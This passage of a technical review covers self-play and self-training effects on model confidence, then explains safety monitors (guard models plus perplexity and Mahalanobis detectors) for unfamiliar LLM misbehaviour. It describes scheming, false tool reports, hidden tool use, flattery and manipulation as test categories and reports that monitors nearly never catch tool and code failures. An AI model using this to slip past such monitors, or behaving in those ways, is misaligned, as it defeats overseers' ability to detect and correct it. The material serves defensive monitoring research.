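where mex is the smallest non-negative whole number missing from the set. The player to move is lost, against perfect play, exactly when $g(s) = 0$. The poisoned square alone has the number 0, and a line of two squares has the number 1, because its only safe move leads to 0. An L-shape of three squares with the poison in its corner leads only to lines of two, so its number is 0. From a 2 by 2 board, a player can reach the L-shape or a line of two, with numbers 0 and 1, so the board's number is 2. The winning move is the one that leaves the L-shape.

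The trained program discovered the general form of this trick on square boards. In the games that Kong and colleagues print, it leaves only the top row and the left column, then mirrors each of its opponent's moves. Rectangular boards lack this symmetry, and the program did much worse on them. The table shows how often its moves agreed with the solver in 60 self-play games per board, and on positions reached by random moves. The last column counts theoretically lost positions from which the player to move still won.

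| Game | Agreement in self-play games | Agreement on random positions | Lost positions later won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 1,700 of 2,165 (78.5%) | 33 of 56 (58.9%) | 117 of 814 (14.4%) |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 487 of 800 (60.9%) | 17 of 34 (50.0%) | 15 of 487 (3.1%) |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 484 of 1,021 (47.4%) | 14 of 35 (40.0%) | 21 of 484 (4.3%) |

All 180 of these games contained mistakes, and on both Chomp boards the first player lost its winning position on the first move. The Connect Four figures may slightly overstate the problem, because the solver ranks quick wins above slower ones and may count a slower winning move as a disagreement.

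The last column shows how self-play can produce misleading labels. When the player to move is in a lost position but wins because the opponent fails to exploit its advantage, the position is labeled a win. The label matches the game's result, but a program trained on it would learn to wrongly rate the position as good for the player to move. In Connect Four, about one in seven theoretically lost positions were labeled wins. The rates for Chomp are lower, probably because the program plays the end of the game well and makes most of its mistakes earlier.

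Kong and colleagues counted these cases in games between finished programs, not in their training data. The count therefore shows that self-play generates misleading results, but not how many entered training or how much harm they did. The rate may differ in training games, which also include deliberate randomness to encourage exploration. The programs were also small. Each Chomp program trained on 7,000 games, so it is hard to say how many of the mistakes would have disappeared with more training. Kong and colleagues warn against generalizing beyond these two games.

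They also added a term to the training loss that rewarded the policy for favouring the solver's best moves in positions from self-play. Agreement with the solver in self-play games rose to 84.9% in Connect Four, 94.8% on the smaller Chomp board and 100% on the larger one. But the share of lost positions later won dropped only on the larger Chomp board, where it reached zero. It rose to 17.4% in Connect Four and 14.0% on the smaller Chomp board.

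The program for the larger Chomp board played all 60 of its games without a mistake but agreed with the solver on only 29 of 35 random positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that perfect play may never reach some of these positions, so the program had little chance to learn them. The program for the smaller board showed the reverse pattern, making mistakes in 26 of 60 games but none in 34 random positions, so these samples are too small to confirm the explanation.

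## Language models trained on their own text

When a language model trains on text it wrote, there may be nothing outside the model to show whether the text is true, unlike in a game of Go, where the rules determine the result. Developers train models this way deliberately, to improve them or to save on labelling costs. It also happens by accident, because the web pages used for training now include text written by other models.

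### Generated tosses counted as real

Suppose a coin of unknown bias $\theta$ lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses. With a uniform prior, the posterior is a Beta(8, 4) distribution, which has a mean of $8/12 \approx 0.667$ and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{8\cdot 4}{12^2\cdot 13}} \approx 0.131.$$

A computer now generates 990 more tosses at the estimated rate of two thirds, giving 660 heads and 330 tails, and a careless statistician counts them as real. The posterior becomes Beta(668, 334). Its mean is still 0.667, but its standard deviation is

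$$\sqrt{\frac{668\cdot 334}{1002^2\cdot 1003}} \approx 0.015.$$

Before the extra simulated tosses, a fair coin was 1.3 standard deviations from the estimate and quite plausible. It is now 11 standard deviations away, even though nobody has tossed the real coin again.

A correct calculation would ignore the generated tosses. Call the real tosses $D$ and the generated ones $G$. The computer used only the estimate from $D$, so once $D$ is known, the probability of $G$ does not depend on $\theta$, and

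$$p(\theta\mid D,G) = \frac{p(G\mid D,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)}{p(G\mid D)} = p(\theta\mid D).$$

Treating $G$ as 990 independent observations of the coin is a mistake because it removes epistemic uncertainty without the data to justify it. Real tosses would narrow the posterior too, as real photographs did for the Bayesian image classifiers, but they would also move the estimate towards the coin's true rate.

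### Pseudo-labels

A classifier can make a similar mistake without keeping a posterior at all. A pseudo-label is a label that the model itself assigns to an unlabelled example. If the model gives answer $m$ the highest probability and then trains on $m$ with the usual cross-entropy loss, the loss and its gradient for each logit $f_k$ are

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_m, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=m].$$

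A training step therefore raises the logit of $m$ and lowers all the others. The formula does not include the true answer, so the model becomes more confident in $m$ whether or not $m$ is correct. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives one a probability of 60%. Two steps of size 1 on the logits raise this to 77% and then 84%. If the model was right on 600 of 1,000 such questions before training, it is still right on 600 afterwards, but 84% confidence would match 840 correct answers.

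In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied this effect in image classifiers, calling it confirmation bias, a term from earlier work. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, plain pseudo-labelling of the rest gave an error of 11.4%. They reduced it to 7.2% with mixup, which discourages extreme confidence by training on blends of two images and their labels. With only 500 labels, the error with mixup was 32.1%, and they had to guarantee a minimum number of correctly labelled images in every batch.

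With both measures, pseudo-labelling matched or beat the best methods of the time. This doesn't contradict the coin example, because the unlabelled photographs were real, and a network can learn something about the boundaries between classes from how they cluster. Text that a model writes from scratch doesn't provide this evidence.

### Five rounds on 3,000 questions

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, measured how repeated self-training changes a language model's confidence. They started with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. In each of five rounds, they had the model write short answers to the same 3,000 trivia questions, then fine-tuned it on those answers for two passes through the data. They tested every version on 600 multiple-choice questions from a general knowledge exam and repeated the procedure with three random seeds.

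They separate two properties of confidence. One is its overall level, which they call temperature because dividing all logits by a constant $T$ can correct it. The other is discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They measure discrimination with AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

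The original model answered 57.3% of the questions correctly with an average confidence of 96.3%. Almost anything that softened such a model would look like an improvement. Sumit and colleagues therefore calibrated it first, with a temperature of about 10.5. This reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.391 to 0.074. ECE sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

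$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_k) - \mathrm{conf}(B_k)\big|,$$

where $B_k$ is the set of answers in bin $k$ and $N$ is the total number. They kept the same temperature for the later versions and recorded the drift, which is average confidence minus accuracy.

After five rounds, accuracy was 56.7% and AUROC had gone from 0.711 to 0.704, a change within the noise. Confidence had risen by 4.9 percentage points. Accuracy on the most confident fifth of answers fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. This was a difference of only eight questions out of 120, but a related measure that gives extra weight to the most confident answers fell clearly in all three runs.

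### Where the sharpening comes from

This drift is not inevitable. If a model trains on random samples from its own distribution $p_\theta$, the average gradient is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big] = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = 0.$$

For the coin, each generated head raises the rate by an amount proportional to $1/\theta$, and each tail lowers it by an amount proportional to $1/(1-\theta)$. Heads occur with probability $\theta$, so these changes cancel on average. The estimated rate in the coin example stayed the same for this reason, but the uncertainty about it shrank. A single network does not record that uncertainty.

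Sumit and colleagues trace the sharpening to two common practices that break this balance. The first is truncated sampling. Their standard procedure drew each token (a word or part of a word) only from the most likely candidates that together make up 95% of the probability. If one token has a probability of 96%, the sampler always chooses it, and training then pushes its probability towards 100%. The sampler had only one choice for 73% of tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds, so the effect reinforces itself. The second practice is training on the same answers for a second epoch. By then the model has already moved towards each answer, so the answers are no longer a random sample from its current distribution.

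They tested this by tracking the entropy of the model's answers, which fell by 60% over four rounds of the standard procedure, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats. The model kept an average of 79.5% of its entropy per round, compared with 85.6% without truncation and 94.4% with a single epoch. With both changes combined, entropy was 0.292 nats at the start and 0.296 at the end. This fits the argument, but only one run tested the combination. That run also ended 7.3 points underconfident on the multiple-choice test, so stable entropy on generated text does not guarantee stable calibration elsewhere.

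### Remedies and rescaling

Researchers have proposed several changes to self-training, mostly to keep the model's output from deteriorating. The table shows how some of them affected confidence after five rounds, averaged over three runs. Truncated cross-entropy ignores tokens that the model already predicts with more than 90% probability. An entropy bonus rewards spread-out predictions. Focal loss gives a token less weight the more confidently the model predicts it. The last row replaces half of the generated answers with correct ones from the dataset. The ECE columns compare the temperature fitted at the start with a new one that Sumit and colleagues chose without labels.

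| Training | AUROC | Accuracy, surest fifth (%) | Drift (points) | ECE, old temperature | ECE, new temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.704 | 80.0 | +4.9 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| One epoch | 0.727 | 84.4 | −1.7 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 0.714 | 83.1 | −1.9 | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.715 | 83.1 | 0.0 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Focal loss | 0.742 | 90.8 | −13.2 | 0.147 | 0.094 |
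| Two untruncated answers per question | 0.742 | 88.3 | −6.9 | 0.112 | 0.089 |
| Half correct answers | 0.720 | 88.1 | −19.0 | 0.192 | 0.074 |

Accuracy stayed between 56% and 57% throughout. The first three remedies kept the confidence level close to where it started but did not significantly improve AUROC. Focal loss and using two answers per question did improve AUROC, but they made the model underconfident. Mixing in correct answers made the model more underconfident than anything else in the table. A further test, run only once, kept just the half of the answers the model was most confident about. This led to a drift of +4.6 points, compared with −0.3 for a random half.

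Sumit and colleagues chose the new temperature so that the model's average entropy on unlabelled questions matched that of the calibrated original. This worked well on large shifts. It reduced the ECE from 0.192 to 0.074 for the model trained on half correct answers, and from 0.247 to 0.057 for an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on correct answers.

The case for rescaling is weaker for standard self-training. Rescaling left the ECE at 0.090, and even a temperature fitted with labels reached only 0.089. There was little room for improvement, because each ECE comes from 300 held-out questions, and with ten bins a perfectly calibrated model would score roughly 0.05 by chance. Rescaling also cannot restore the lost accuracy among the surest answers, because dividing all logits by one constant hardly changes which answers the model is surest of. The method also assumes that accuracy has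 stayed the same. If self-training had lowered it, matching the model's old level of uncertainty would leave the model overconfident.

The best combination was focal loss followed by rescaling, which gave an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.699 for standard training with the same rescaling. Some of this advantage may come from weaker training on the generated answers, since training on a random half of them also raised AUROC. Sumit and colleagues could not distinguish the two explanations with three runs. They compared the remedies on only one small model and did not correct their significance tests for multiple comparisons.

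### Judging an answer and training on it

A model can also be overconfident about its own answers without any self-training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six chat models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They presented the same answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as coming from the user. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own, depending on how the researchers asked.

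The model is the same in both versions, so this bias goes away when someone presents the answer as the user's. But overconfidence from self-training is in the model's parameters and affects later questions regardless of their phrasing. The size of the bias may also differ in ordinary use, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attributed each of the four options to the model in turn. Three quarters of its supposed answers were therefore wrong, and many were answers it would not have chosen.

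*Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two models that criticized and revised their own answers over several rounds, mostly through prompting rather than fine-tuning. Calibration error tended to rise from round to round. Fine-tuning improved calibration in the weaker model and worsened it in the stronger one. The training examples came from earlier work on self-correction, so this was not a test of training on the model's own raw answers.

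The two effects could combine if a model's biased judgements became its training labels. But a model's judgement of itself can also be useful. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, trained models to match the confidence they state to a true-or-false check of the same answer. They computed the check with a frozen copy of the original model and compared the answer with alternatives, because models tend to affirm whatever they are shown. If $c$ is the stated confidence and $c^*$ the result of the check, the target is

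$$\hat{c} = c + 0.5\cdot\mathrm{clip}(c^*-c,\,-0.15,\,0.15),$$

where clip limits the difference to the given range. A stated confidence of 0.90 and a check of 0.30 give a target of 0.825. Across four small models, this reduced ECE by 56–78%. Training on self-generated signals can therefore lower confidence as well as raise it. Here the model already contained a more accurate estimate than the one it stated, and training copied that estimate from one output to another.

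### Model collapse

Self-training over many rounds can also damage what a model can produce. Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse in 2024. Sumit and colleagues, summarizing that work and related studies, report that the learned distribution narrows, rare content disappears, and performance eventually falls. Their own experiment did not come close to collapse, since accuracy barely changed over five rounds.

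The coin shows how it happens. Suppose each round estimates the rate from ten new tosses generated at the previous round's rate and discards the old ones. If the current rate is $p$ and the next is $p'$, then with $n$ tosses per round

$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = p, \qquad \mathbb{E}[p'(1-p')] = \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\,p(1-p).$$

On average the rate stays the same, but the variability of a toss, $p(1-p)$, shrinks by a tenth per round and is down to about 12% of its starting value after 20 rounds. Eventually all ten tosses land the same way, the rate becomes 0 or 1, and the other side never appears again. Rare outcomes disappear first, as rare words and facts do when a language model is trained on its own text.

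Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that the predicted collapse depends on discarding the real data, and that accumulating real and generated data together prevents it. In the coin example, if each round keeps all earlier tosses and adds ten generated ones, later rounds change the estimate less and less. Starting from ten real tosses, the expected variability falls by only about 6% in total, however many rounds follow. Accumulating data does not prevent false confidence, however. After 99 rounds, 990 of the 1,000 tosses are generated, and anyone who again counts them all as real gets a standard deviation of about 0.015.

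The other reply is to verify generated text before training on it. A reliable external check, such as running a program or testing a formal proof, adds information that the model did not have. Sumit and colleagues cite work by Yi and colleagues (2025) in which the gains from an external verifier level off or reverse unless the verifier is perfectly reliable. Evidence is mixed on letting the model choose its own training data. Fu and colleagues (2025) proved that filtering by the model's confidence prevents collapse in the setting they analysed, while Qiao and colleagues (2026) found that selection can speed up collapse when the selected data are biased. Sumit and colleagues' single test of confidence filtering suggests that a filter which prevents collapse may still increase overconfidence.

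### Majority votes as rewards

Some kinds of self-training improve accuracy a great deal. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each mathematics question, treated the most common one as correct, and used reinforcement learning to reward answers that agreed with it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a difficult competition for school students, and its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, despite a slight fall on science questions. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

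The models trained on the test questions without the answers, but those trained on one benchmark also improved on others. More surprisingly, the trained models' average accuracy exceeded the accuracy of the original model's majority vote. If training had only made each model give its most common answers more often, its accuracy could not have exceeded that of the original vote.

For a single question considered alone, that ceiling does apply. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive the ideal update for a question on which a share $p$ of the model's answers agrees with the majority:

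$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. With $\beta=1$, an answer with a share of 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, whether or not it is correct. *SIMIT* (2026) adds that this runaway growth depends on the penalty. If the penalty always refers to the original model, the share reaches 64% and stays there, which suppresses a correct minority answer without eliminating it.

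*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two errors in majority voting. The majority in a small sample may differ from the model's most common answer, or that most common answer may itself be wrong. Sampling more answers reduces the first error but can't correct the second, much as the 990 generated tosses could not correct the estimate from the first ten.

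In He and colleagues' experiments, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on majority votes at first matched or beat one trained on true answers, but later its accuracy fell while its rewards kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they found, the decline began after about 1,000 training steps. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) also describes early gains and a risk of later collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports more stable training when the reward comes from another view of the data or from a source other than the current model.

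### Why wrong votes can still help

The single-question analysis leaves out that all questions update the same parameters. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that at practical batch sizes, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the rest comes from the other questions in the batch. Correct majorities push the parameters in a common direction, while wrong ones mostly push in unrelated directions and cancel. The sum of $B$ unrelated pushes grows like $\sqrt{B}$, but a shared push grows like $B$, so the shared push dominates in a large batch.

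In an experiment that corrupted true labels, randomly reversing 30% of the rewards left the average direction of the update unchanged. Reversing about the same share by a common rule, based on the length of the response, turned the average update roughly at a right angle to the correct one, and even slightly against it. The number of wrong labels therefore matters less than whether the errors have something in common, as they would with a widespread misconception.

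The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 hard MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, the majority answer was correct on 13 of these 66. Of the hard problems with an originally correct majority answer, about 4% had a wrong one after training. The training thus spread useful information from some problems to others. This is compatible with the coin example, because the model already had the information but had been using it poorly.

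On MATH-500, rewarding the model for matching the majority of its own answers raised the accuracy of a 64-answer vote from 74.7% to 77.2%, while rewarding it for matching the true answers raised it to 84.5%. Training on majority votes also made the model put more weight on wrong majority answers. The share of its answers that agreed with the majority exceeded the share that were correct by 9 points at the start and 15 points at step 20, while with true answers the gap stayed at 9 to 10 points. The training runs used one model from the Qwen family, which Wilson and colleagues note can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

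How a model trains on the votes also matters. Kulkarni (2025), in *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models*, asked a small vision-language model to identify product details in shop photographs, such as the pattern on a suitcase. Its accuracy was 75.1% after a little training on labelled examples. Further training to reproduce its own majority answers lowered this to 66.5%. When Kulkarni used majority answers to form pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and trained the model to favour the preferred ones, accuracy rose to 85.7%. Both methods used real photographs, so unlabelled real data alone did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

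### What happens to the detector

There is little direct evidence on how self-training affects out-of-distribution (OOD) scores. Sumit and colleagues did not measure OOD scores, and their test questions compare right and wrong answers rather than familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The closest evidence concerns reinforcement learning with verified answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that this training concentrates probability on a few responses and so produces confident errors when the inputs change. Hedna and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Damani and colleagues in which standard reinforcement learning worsened calibration on unfamiliar data. Both results concern confidence, and neither shows whether a detector would become worse at ranking familiar inputs against unfamiliar ones.

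If self-training doubles every logit in a two-class model, an unfamiliar input that used to have a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 70% now scores 84.5%. A detector that flags inputs below 80% would have caught this input before but now misses it. The ranking of inputs has not changed, so the AUROC is the same, and a new threshold computed from familiar inputs would restore the old miss rate. An engineer who keeps the old threshold would see fewer false alarms and might mistake this for an improvement.

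Real self-training may not sharpen predictions equally on all inputs. If it raised confidence more on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones, the AUROC would fall, and changing the threshold could not correct this. The opposite is also possible, and the published calibration figures do not show which is more common. A distance score would need new reference features, because fine-tuning changes the encoder. The coin example suggests that if all the members of an ensemble train on the same generated answers, they will tend to agree more, and their disagreement will understate the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty.

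A likelihood-based detector might err in the other direction. If collapse removes rare content from what the model has learned, rare human text will have a low likelihood and cause false alarms, while the model's own typical phrasing will have a very high one. Self-training also changes which inputs count as familiar. Once the model's answers are part of its training data, a false statement it has written thousands of times is in-distribution, so a detector working as designed will accept it.

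## Monitors that look for unfamiliar misbehaviour in language models

Companies that deploy a language model often run a second model, called a guard model, which reads each conversation and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. A guard model is a classifier trained on labelled examples, and nobody can label a kind of misbehaviour that has not yet appeared. An OOD detector might help if unfamiliar misbehaviour makes a conversation look unlike the safe ones in the training data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

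### A deliberately narrow training set

Testing a guard model on unfamiliar failures requires kinds of failure that it has never trained on. These are hard to find because existing guard models have trained on most of the known kinds, and developers would soon train on any new kind that a benchmark made public. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on data that left out several known kinds of failure, then tested the models on those kinds.

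The guard models' training set has 85,164 conversations. The prompts come from a public collection of requests to an assistant. A language model wrote the responses with varying degrees of harmful intent. The labels "safe" and "unsafe" come from another model's grades of how harmful each response was.

In four of the seven test sets, the prompts differ from those in training. These sets cover jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), false reports about the use of software tools, tool use hidden from the user, and insecure code. The other three draw their prompts from the same source as the training data but contain new kinds of response: scheming towards a hidden goal, extreme flattery, and attempts to control the user.

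To check for leaks, Feng and colleagues had a language model judge whether samples of the training data already showed the property defining each test set. The match rate was at most 4%, except that 7.8% of the sampled guard training data matched the description of controlling behaviour. They attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the judge. If some are genuine, controlling behaviour, which the guard model detects best, is also the most familiar of the seven kinds.

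### Adding two scores

The benchmark's simplest OOD score is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the usual definition is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\Big).$$

Feng and colleagues used two main scores. The first is perplexity, which they computed with a model they had fine-tuned only on safe conversations. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step. The second is the Mahalanobis distance of a conversation's activations from those of the safe training conversations, using activations from the guard model's final hidden layer at the last token.

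To combine the guard model's score $G(x)$ with an OOD score $U(x)$, Feng and colleagues multiply the second by a constant $\lambda$ and add the two:

$$C(x) = G(x) + \lambda\, U(x).$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the largest value that does not reduce the detection of familiar unsafe conversations. The alarm threshold is the score that only 1% of familiar safe conversations exceed (about 22 of the 2,160 in the test set).

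Suppose that $\lambda = 0.05$ and the threshold for the combined score is 1. An ordinary safe conversation with a guard score of −5 and a distance of 60 has a combined score of −2 and passes. An unfamiliar failure with a guard score of −2 and a distance of 90 has a combined score of 2.5, so the monitor flags it, although the guard score alone indicates that it is fairly safe. But the monitor also flags a harmless, unusual conversation with a guard score of −5 and a distance of 140, because its combined score is 2.

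### Recall on seven unfamiliar failures

The table shows recall, the percentage of unsafe conversations that a monitor flags. The monitors are built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters.

| Test set | Conversations | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 784 | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 583 | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
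| False reports about tools | 1,458 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool use | 1,488 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 1,998 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 1,006 | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 2,203 | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling behaviour | 1,499 | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Published average | | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar sets | | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

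Feng and colleagues report average recall on unfamiliar failures of 38.8% for the guard model and 45.7% with both detectors. Those averages can be reproduced only by including the familiar unsafe set along with the seven unfamiliar ones. Over the seven unfamiliar sets alone, recall is 31.3% and 39.2%, so the detectors add about 8 points instead of 7.

The gain comes almost entirely from four of the seven sets. No method reached 20% on the other three, which are the two tool sets and insecure code. The best result on those three was 14.7% on hidden tool use, from a language model prompted to grade how well the conversation followed a set of principles. That model did much worse than the guard model elsewhere.

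The Mahalanobis result may also be somewhat optimistic. Feng and colleagues did not tune $\lambda$ on unfamiliar data, but they used the test sets to compare six ways of extracting activations. The one they adopted averages 38.1% recall on the unfamiliar sets, while the other five range from 31.9% to 33.4%, hardly better than the guard model alone. Training attaches the classifier to the guard model's last token, which is a good reason to extract activations there, but an engineer without the test sets might have chosen differently.

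### Why tool and code failures pass

Perplexity averages over the whole conversation, so a few odd tokens barely change it. A conversation of 500 tokens with an average surprise of 2 nats has a perplexity of 7.4. If five tokens are each 6 nats more surprising than usual, the average rises by 0.06 nats and the perplexity becomes 7.8. If 200 tokens are each 1 nat more surprising, the perplexity becomes 11.0. Feng and colleagues found this pattern when they looked at individual tokens. Flattery runs through a whole response, whereas a false report about a tool contains few surprising words.

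A language model may assign high probability to the tokens of a false statement. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) studied assistants that fill in details of a tool call, such as a date, that the user never gave. The models often invented these details with high confidence. The entropy of the model's token predictions detected the inventions with an AUROC of 0.674 on tasks like those used for training and 0.485, no better than guessing, on unfamiliar ones.

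The Mahalanobis score fails for a different reason. Feng and colleagues plotted the two main directions of variation in the activations of a guard model with 32 billion parameters. Familiar conversations, both safe and unsafe, lay mostly along a single line. Examples of flattery and controlling behaviour fell near the same line, so their Mahalanobis distance added little to the classifier's output. As with the image classifier that could not tell dogs from cats, training had not required the network to represent the difference.

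Insecure code and the tool failures lay further from the line, and Feng and colleagues point out that adding the distance produced the largest relative gains there. But recall on both started near zero. For this model, it rose from 0.6% to 3.6% on false reports about tools and from zero to 3.2% on insecure code, while it rose from 32.0% to 54.2% on jailbreaks. The collapse onto one line therefore explains the modest gains on flattery better than the failures on tools and code. The guard score is a likelier cause of those failures. Tool calls in the training data always succeed and are labelled "safe", so the guard model tends to treat any conversation with a tool call as safe, and a moderate distance is not enough to outweigh that.

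Feng and colleagues also tried taking the highest score from an ensemble of five guard models. The models' outputs were strongly correlated, so the highest score carried little more information than any single one. Average recall on the unfamiliar sets was 29.5%, slightly below that of a single guard model.

### False alarms on harmless novelty

The 1% limit on false alarms applies only to familiar conversations. Feng and colleagues tested harmless but unfamiliar ones by machine-translating 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them. With perplexity added, the monitor flagged 10.9%. With Mahalanobis distance, it flagged 98.4%, although that score had flagged only 2.7% of false reports about tools. Perplexity alone provides 5 of the 8 points gained on the unfamiliar sets, so most of the benefit is available with far fewer of these false alarms.

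Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the examples that define the Mahalanobis distance cut its false alarms from 98.4% to 7.6%, with no change in recall on the misbehaviour sets. A rough calculation shows how so few examples can have such an effect. Suppose that $m$ of the $n$ reference examples are displaced by $\delta$ in a direction where the others have standard deviation $\sigma$. The variance in that direction becomes approximately $\sigma^2 + (m/n)\,\delta^2$, so the squared distance of another conversation with the same displacement falls from $\delta^2/\sigma^2$ to

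$$\frac{\delta^2}{\sigma^2 + \frac{m}{n}\,\delta^2} < \frac{n}{m}.$$

When 20 examples among 40,000 are displaced by 100 standard deviations, their distance falls from 100 to about 41. Feng and colleagues give a typical range of 50 to 100 for whole conversations, so a distance of 41 in one direction would no longer stand out.

They conclude that developers can easily remove such false alarms after confirming that the conversations are harmless. This is persuasive when the novelty is a language, which is easy to recognize and appears in many conversations. It is less persuasive for the many small kinds of novelty in ordinary use, because each would raise alarms until someone had reviewed enough of them.

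Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, found the same problem with six other models. They trained their detectors only on the activations of safe responses. At a 5% false-alarm rate, Mahalanobis distance caught 41–64% of unsafe responses on the five larger models. When they added two kinds of harmless text that were missing from the safe examples, one of their own detectors flagged 12–92% of it, depending on the model. On three of the six models, that detector's AUROC fell below 0.5, so it tended to rank safe inputs as stranger than unsafe ones.

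To reduce false alarms on new harmless text, the researchers grouped the safe examples into clusters and rescaled the score within each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data. The false alarm rate on the harmless text dropped to at most 4.1%. This works because the unsafe and the harmless new inputs mostly fall into different clusters. It also relies on labelled samples of the same unsafe and harmless material that appears in the test, so the result is weak evidence of how the detectors would handle novelty of a kind nobody has labelled. An ordinary supervised classifier came within about two points of the repaired detectors in AUROC.

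*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compares the embedding of each text, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, with those of about 40,000 safe examples. It reports a more optimistic result: a detector trained on safe English text works in more than 14 languages with very few false alarms. However, as the paper describes its tests, the harmful examples come from each benchmark and the safe ones from a withheld part of the same safe collection. A detector could therefore do well on harmful prompts in another language by reacting to the language rather than the harm. The MOOD result shows why a test also needs harmless conversations in that language. Ganguly and colleagues also assume that harmful prompts must deviate from normal language, but three of MOOD's test sets pair ordinary prompts with harmful responses.

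Updates to the monitored model can also cause false alarms. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports on monitors that read a model's activations and stay fixed while developers change the model. A general check for distribution shift detected most of the updates that damaged the monitor, but it also flagged about half of the harmless ones.

### Detectors against a larger classifier

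Feng and colleagues argue that every monitoring system should include OOD detection because it improves recall more than using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. Their evidence comes from the Qwen2.5 family of models. A guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors had a published average of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for one with 32 billion parameters and no detectors. Over the seven unfamiliar sets, the figures were 29.9% and 28.5%. These differences are slight, and the larger model was still clearly better at detecting controlling behaviour.

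The claim does not hold for the Gemma 2 family. The 2-billion-parameter model with both detectors reached a published average of 34.8%, below the 40.4% of the 27-billion-parameter guard model alone. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit the 27-billion-parameter model. If so, better settings would widen its lead.

The value of the detectors also depends on how many false alarms an operator accepts. If at most 0.5% of familiar safe conversations may trigger an alarm, adding both detectors raises the published average recall for Gemma 2 9B only from 33.7% to 35.5%. At 2%, adding Mahalanobis distance raises it from 44.1% to 56.3%. Without detectors, the guard model's recall at a 2% false-alarm rate is nearly as high as its recall with them at 1%.

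More varied training data may be a stronger alternative to the detectors than a larger model. For each of the seven test sets, Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on the original data plus the other six sets, then tested it on the withheld set. For Gemma 2 9B, average recall was 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the guard model trained only on the original data and combined with both detectors. Recall rose from 37.1% to 81.6% on scheming and from 2.8% to 40.7% on hidden tool use, but remained at 1.9% on insecure code.

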